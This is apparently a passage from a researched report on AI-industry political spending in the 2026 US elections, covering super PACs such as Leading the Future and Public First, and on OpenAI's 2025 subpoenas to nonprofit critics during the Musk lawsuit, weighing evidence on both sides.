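Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and planned to align with the White House AI adviser David Sacks and support both parties, Fortune reported. It spends money to support Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Its main funders are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

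The network claimed to have raised more than $125 million in 2025, while filings show $50.1 million for its super PAC, Leading the Future, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The larger figure covers affiliated groups and probably counts pledges, perhaps including the $25 million that the Brockmans never paid. By April 2026 the network claimed a total of more than $140 million. Venture capital supplied all of the $25 million that Leading the Future raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

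Some of the network's methods drew complaints. Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run anonymous X accounts supporting its side of the debate, days after OpenAI publicly criticised such tactics. The Campaign Legal Center alleges in its complaint that Think Big and American Mission hid what they were buying by paying through shell companies.

Leading the Future's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan. The group spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First, an Anthropic-backed network that wants stronger AI safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

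Bores came second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally. The attack also helped its rivals raise money. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) reports that Public First's nonprofit arm took in $20 million in ten days that June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending.

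*AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported that industry groups had won nearly all of their races by April. Leading the Future grew cautious after the New York primary. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Both networks had mixed results in the closer races.

| Race | Money from the two networks | Winner |
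|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and an allied group that supports data centres | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future | Don Davis (D) |
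| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) |

The figure for South Carolina is a range because Sataua's count differs from White's (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that OpenAI employees had promised to support, spent $612,000 against Buckhout, whom Brockman's money had helped in the primary.

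White argues that victories in safe seats are weak evidence of a super PAC's power, because those candidates were going to win anyway. The defeats are also hard to interpret, because Democrats took control of Congress that night and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans who might have lost even without AI money. The best evidence that the money did harm comes from South Carolina, where Andrews used it to attack her opponent as "Data Center Darline". Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

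### Anthropic's money on the other side

Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the opposing network, in early 2026. On July 22, Reuters reported a $20 million donation that appears to be an additional gift. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added $1 million personally, and other Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that Public First's super PAC raised in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

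*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money on the condition that it not pay for elections. The gifts can still free up money for campaigns, because a nonprofit that covers its other work with Anthropic's money has more left from other donors. Anthropic's corporate involvement is therefore clearer than OpenAI's. Its gifts are of the same order as the Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future, but they made up only about a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June.

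### Whether the money bought policy

The argument that Brockman bought policy starts with the timing. He attended a White House dinner for technology executives on September 4, 2025, and the gift to MAGA Inc. came eight days later. On December 11, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. The public learned of the gift only after that, when MAGA Inc. filed its half-year report. The Campaign Legal Center argues more broadly that the industry's early gifts to Trump earned it influence over policy.

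But the administration already supported the policy in the order. Trump had called for a single federal rule in July, and House Republicans had passed a moratorium on state AI laws in May. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for preemption, so Trump would have heard the same request without Brockman. The dinner came before the gift, so Brockman had access to the president before he gave anything to MAGA Inc.

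A gift can also keep a politician committed to a position he has already taken. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump pursued it by executive order when he could have let it drop. Donors may have encouraged him, but the public record gives no way to separate their influence from his own preference. Many donors wanted the same thing, which weakens the case against Brockman more than the case against the industry, because their gifts could have mattered together even if no single gift did.

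If Brockman hoped his $25 million gift would win favours for OpenAI, it achieved little. The order benefits every AI developer and gives OpenAI no special advantage. Six months later the White House asked the company to restrict the release of its next model, and in November 2026 Trump was still rejecting the kind of binding rules that OpenAI had begun to request.

Leading the Future's money could make legislators afraid to sponsor AI bills, and Bores's defeat may have had that effect on some of them. But Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 while the campaign against Bores was under way, and Build American AI then endorsed the law.

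### Safeguards in public, a fight against state rules in private giving

Brockman's critics also accuse him of inconsistency. In November 2026 he and Altman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but he had helped fund a group that spent $10 million in 2025 campaigning for federal preemption and millions more opposing the co-author of a state safety law.

His defenders can reply that a national framework is itself a safeguard because it would protect people in states that never pass an AI law and could draw on federal testers' classified knowledge. Brockman's views may also have changed between his 2025 gifts and the 2026 proposal. He said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending decisions, and he stopped giving. The group also changed its position, endorsing the RAISE Act after spending millions to oppose Bores. Transformer noted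 that this change followed OpenAI's own shift on state laws.

The reply holds only if the framework contains binding duties. Congress had passed no such duties when Leading the Future ran its preemption campaign, so overriding state laws then would have left developers with fewer obligations. OpenAI's 2026 proposals would create such duties, but in the autumn of 2026 Leading the Future still wanted light regulation and still supported candidates who opposed strict rules.

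The gift to MAGA Inc. is harder to defend on these grounds because it supports a president who wants to remove state AI laws without replacing them with robust regulation.

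## The subpoenas to nonprofits: routine discovery or intimidation

In August 2025, the month Leading the Future launched and Lehane wrote to Newsom about SB 53, OpenAI's lawyers served subpoenas on small nonprofits that had criticised the company. OpenAI says it was gathering evidence to defend itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Several of the nonprofits say it used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate them.

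### Musk's lawsuit and the rules on subpoenas

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its early years. In *Musk v. Altman*, filed in 2024, he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against him in April 2025, which gave it a reason to investigate Musk's conduct as well as defend itself.

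Musk lost on May 18, 2026. A nine-person jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the form. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Musk had worked with any of OpenAI's critics.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side collects evidence. A third-party subpoena orders people outside the case to hand over documents or testify. In federal court, a lawyer can issue one without a judge's approval. If the recipient objects in writing, the lawyer must either ask a judge to enforce the demand or drop it. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena.

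The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, which is a lenient test because a document need not prove anything by itself. The demand must also be proportional to what the case needs, and lawyers must take reasonable steps to spare outsiders undue burden or expense. OpenAI had already lost an argument about proportionality in February that year, when a federal judge in a copyright case refused its request for evidence from a similar case against Meta, calling it a "broad swath of information", according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025).

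The First Amendment gives advocacy groups further protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to name its members, because exposure would deter people from joining. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the state had not tailored the rule narrowly to its purpose.

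Both cases concerned demands by state officials. But in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California applied similar protection to discovery between private parties. If a group shows that disclosure would deter its members or supporters, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. The court was protecting messages among a campaign's core organisers, so an advocate's messages to legislators or to a company's former employees might get less protection.

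### Whom OpenAI served

At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They include Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

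Encode has three full-time staff. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served it with one subpoena in early August and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with another. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September, but early coverage, such as Gizmodo's summary, focused on the demands about Musk and Meta.

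Calvin published his own account on October 10, after Newsom signed SB 53, and revealed that OpenAI had also asked for his private communications about the bill. He said in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) that he had waited because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits.

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The group had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and had organised an open letter about the restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. On August 19 a process server came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with subpoenas for him and his organisation. OpenAI wanted the names of all the group's funders and the group's documents about OpenAI's governance. *These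 nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that handing those over would have exposed confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees.

### The nine requests to Encode

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Calvin the same day and published the full list of documents OpenAI had requested, so that people could judge its purpose for themselves. The blogger thezvi reproduces the list in *OpenAI #15*.

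| Subject | Requests | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and his suspected allies | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | Any role Musk had in founding Encode, funding it or organising the open letter; any coordination or messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or FLI |
| Bids for OpenAI | 9 | Documents about the February 2025 offer by Musk's group, or any other bid |
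| All funders | 5 | The name of every funder, with the amount and date of each gift |
| Policy work | 6, 7 | All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and all documents about SB 53 |

The five requests in the first row fit OpenAI's explanation because each is limited to Musk or to people and organisations that OpenAI suspected of working with him. Musk had tried to recruit Zuckerberg for his takeover bid, and he gave FLI $10 million in 2015. If Encode had no contact with any of them, it could say so in a sentence.

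In request 5, OpenAI sought information about every donor, however small the gift, which is the kind of sweeping demand that the Supreme Court rejected in *Bonta*. This request also has a reasonable defence, because a donor can hide a gift by routing it through other organisations, and a search for Musk's name might then miss it. But request 4 already covered money that Musk gave "directly or indirectly", and OpenAI could have asked for a sworn statement or limited request 5 to large gifts.

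In request 6, OpenAI asked for material on the subject of the lawsuit. But it already had its own governance records, so the new information would have been what its critics were saying about them and to whom.

Request 7 is the hardest to connect to the case. It covers all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI," including those about Musk's involvement, so Encode would have had to produce its drafts, strategy and messages to legislators even if none of them mentioned him. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's obligations as a charity, and SB 53 mattered to it only if Musk was behind the campaign for the bill. OpenAI's lawyers could have asked only for documents about his role in that campaign, as they did with the open letter in request 8.

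OpenAI also had a lobbying interest in Encode's response. While the company was asking Newsom to let companies like itself satisfy the state's requirements through other agreements, its lawyers were asking Encode, a leading supporter of the bill, for its files. Courts often let subpoena recipients mark documents as confidential, which can keep them from a company's lobbyists. Even with that protection, Encode would have had to give OpenAI's lawyers the names of everyone it had talked to about the bill.

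LASST's subpoena suggests that request 7 was not an isolated mistake. According to Field, OpenAI asked the group for its communications about SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. AB 501 had a plain link to the lawsuit, but SB 1047, like SB 53, was about the safety of AI models.

### OpenAI's defence

Kwon mainly argued that Encode had involved itself in the case. It was among the first outside groups to file a brief in support of Musk, and Kwon wrote that a safety organisation siding with him "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company.

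Encode did file an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider who wants to inform the court. The title of its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) limits its support to "the part" of Musk's motion that sought to stop the restructuring. Encode (2024) announced that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton supported its effort. Delaware's attorney general also filed a brief on the restructuring, and former OpenAI employees tried to. Many people who worried about AI safety opposed the plan for their own reasons, so Encode's brief was weak evidence of a link to Musk. It still gave OpenAI a reason to ask about one, and filing a brief does not make a group immune from discovery.

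Kwon said that Encode had not fully disclosed its backers. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, had accused the critics generally of evading the question of "who is really funding them". Voters and legislators may well want to know whether a rival company is paying for a campaign.

However, a private company has no general right to that information. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned alongside several of the subpoenaed groups, accepts that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to evidence about Musk from third parties, provided its requests were well founded and narrow. He also says that Encode's brief included information about its funding. O'Leary referred to backers with "direct equity stakes in competitors", which covers far more than Musk. Such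 backing may be a fair topic for public debate, but a subpoena must seek information relevant to the lawsuit.

OpenAI has published little to justify its suspicions about particular groups. In CANI's case, one clue was that its chair lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company told the San Francisco Standard that they had named it after what the street used to be called. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said the foundation had told OpenAI months before receiving its subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk.

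Kwon's third argument was that the word "all" in request 7, which critics had pointed to, was standard drafting. He said lawyers on each side then object, refuse and negotiate until they agree on something narrower. Lawyers do often open with broad requests, but Encode objected, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, but he does not mention any offer to drop request 7. He wrote that Encode's counsel had denied having some material and refused to provide the rest, and that "discovery is now closed".

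The same argument leaves out the cost of negotiating, since a small group has to hire a lawyer before any narrowing can begin. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that broad opening demands might be appropriate between large corporations but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

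Kwon's explanation of why a deputy served Calvin at home is more convincing. He said that OpenAI's outside law firm used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that the server called Calvin in advance. Delivering a subpoena by hand is ordinary practice. An evening visit from a deputy can be frightening, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

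This defence fits The Midas Project much less well than it fits Encode, because Midas had filed nothing in the case. Kwon described it as one of several groups, some "suddenly newly formed", that had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring. On that reasoning, anyone who publicly opposed the restructuring could expect a subpoena. Johnston said OpenAI could have checked his group's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. Kwon correctly pointed out that the Midas subpoena did not mention SB 53.

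According to Page, LASST and Ekō had not filed briefs either. LASST may have had an indirect link to the case, since a lawyer listed on Encode's motion, T. Whitmer, appears to be the Tyler Whitmer who later ran LASST. That could explain OpenAI's interest in the group, though not its request about SB 1047.

### The magistrate judge's order

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, and thezvi uses the ruling to rebut Kwon. The order was narrower than either suggests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the order blocked, for the time being, further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta and Zuckerberg played in it.

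The dispute began when OpenAI asked the court to make Meta hand over documents about the bid. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta objected, saying that it had not joined the bid and that OpenAI should ask those who had. According to Malay Mail (2025), Musk's lawyers said that he and his company xAI had already provided their documents and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case.

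The judge had earlier allowed discovery about the bid, but wrote that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". This supports the complaint that OpenAI's lawyers asked for too much, and bears directly on request 9 and, less clearly, on the parts of requests 2 and 3 that mention Meta. But the judge did not decide whether OpenAI could ask Encode about SB 53 or the Midas Project about its donors. OpenAI apparently never asked a judge to enforce those demands, so the First Amendment question went untested.

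OpenAI continued to issue subpoenas after the order. FLI received one on October 2, after its president, Max Tegmark, was served personally in August. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, called the subpoenas "quite broad".

### Criticism from OpenAI's own staff

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's account within hours. Writing in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that "this doesn't seem great". He argued that OpenAI could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could fight him with information that was already public.

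Achiam warned that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, but he did not accuse his colleagues of setting out to intimidate anyone. He also recalled an earlier scandal over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising OpenAI, when the company admitted its mistake and corrected it. This time Kwon defended the subpoenas, and did so again a few days later.

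Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". She had resigned after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, so she was hardly neutral. Achiam's criticism carries more weight because he still worked at OpenAI and took a risk by criticizing his employer.

### Intent and effect

No public document shows why OpenAI's lawyers included SB 53 in the requests, or whether Lehane's team was involved in the decision. The argument that the subpoenas were intimidation rests on how broad they were and who received them. Page notes that Encode, LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project all had both campaigned against the restructuring and criticised Musk. The timing also looks suspicious, because California was then debating SB 53 and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing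 the restructuring.

The court's timetable could also explain when OpenAI sent the subpoenas. Kwon said on October 10 that discovery had closed, and lawyers commonly send subpoenas as a deadline approaches. OpenAI also does not appear to have subpoenaed every critic. The Tech Oversight Project, which released *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena by late October.

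The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases, suggested that OpenAI might instead have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This would explain the overreach without a plan to silence anyone. It does less to explain why Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step" after he had read the requests. Kwon's defence does not prove that OpenAI intended to intimidate its critics in August, but by October its leadership knew what the lawyers had asked for and stood by it.

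The effects of the subpoenas are easier to establish. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which he said saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after receiving his subpoena, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. The groups faced these burdens even though Encode refused to hand over any documents and Johnston avoided producing most of what OpenAI wanted.

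OpenAI appears never to have apologised for the requests or formally withdrawn them. On a web page about Musk that it updated after the 2026 verdict, OpenAI still accuses him of running a "smear campaign" through intermediaries, but it does not name any of the subpoenaed nonprofits as intermediaries.

Calvin kept criticising OpenAI's lobbying on state bills in 2026, and Johnston kept speaking publicly about the subpoenas. This is limited evidence of how the subpoenas affected other groups, because a group deterred from criticising OpenAI would have had little reason to announce it.
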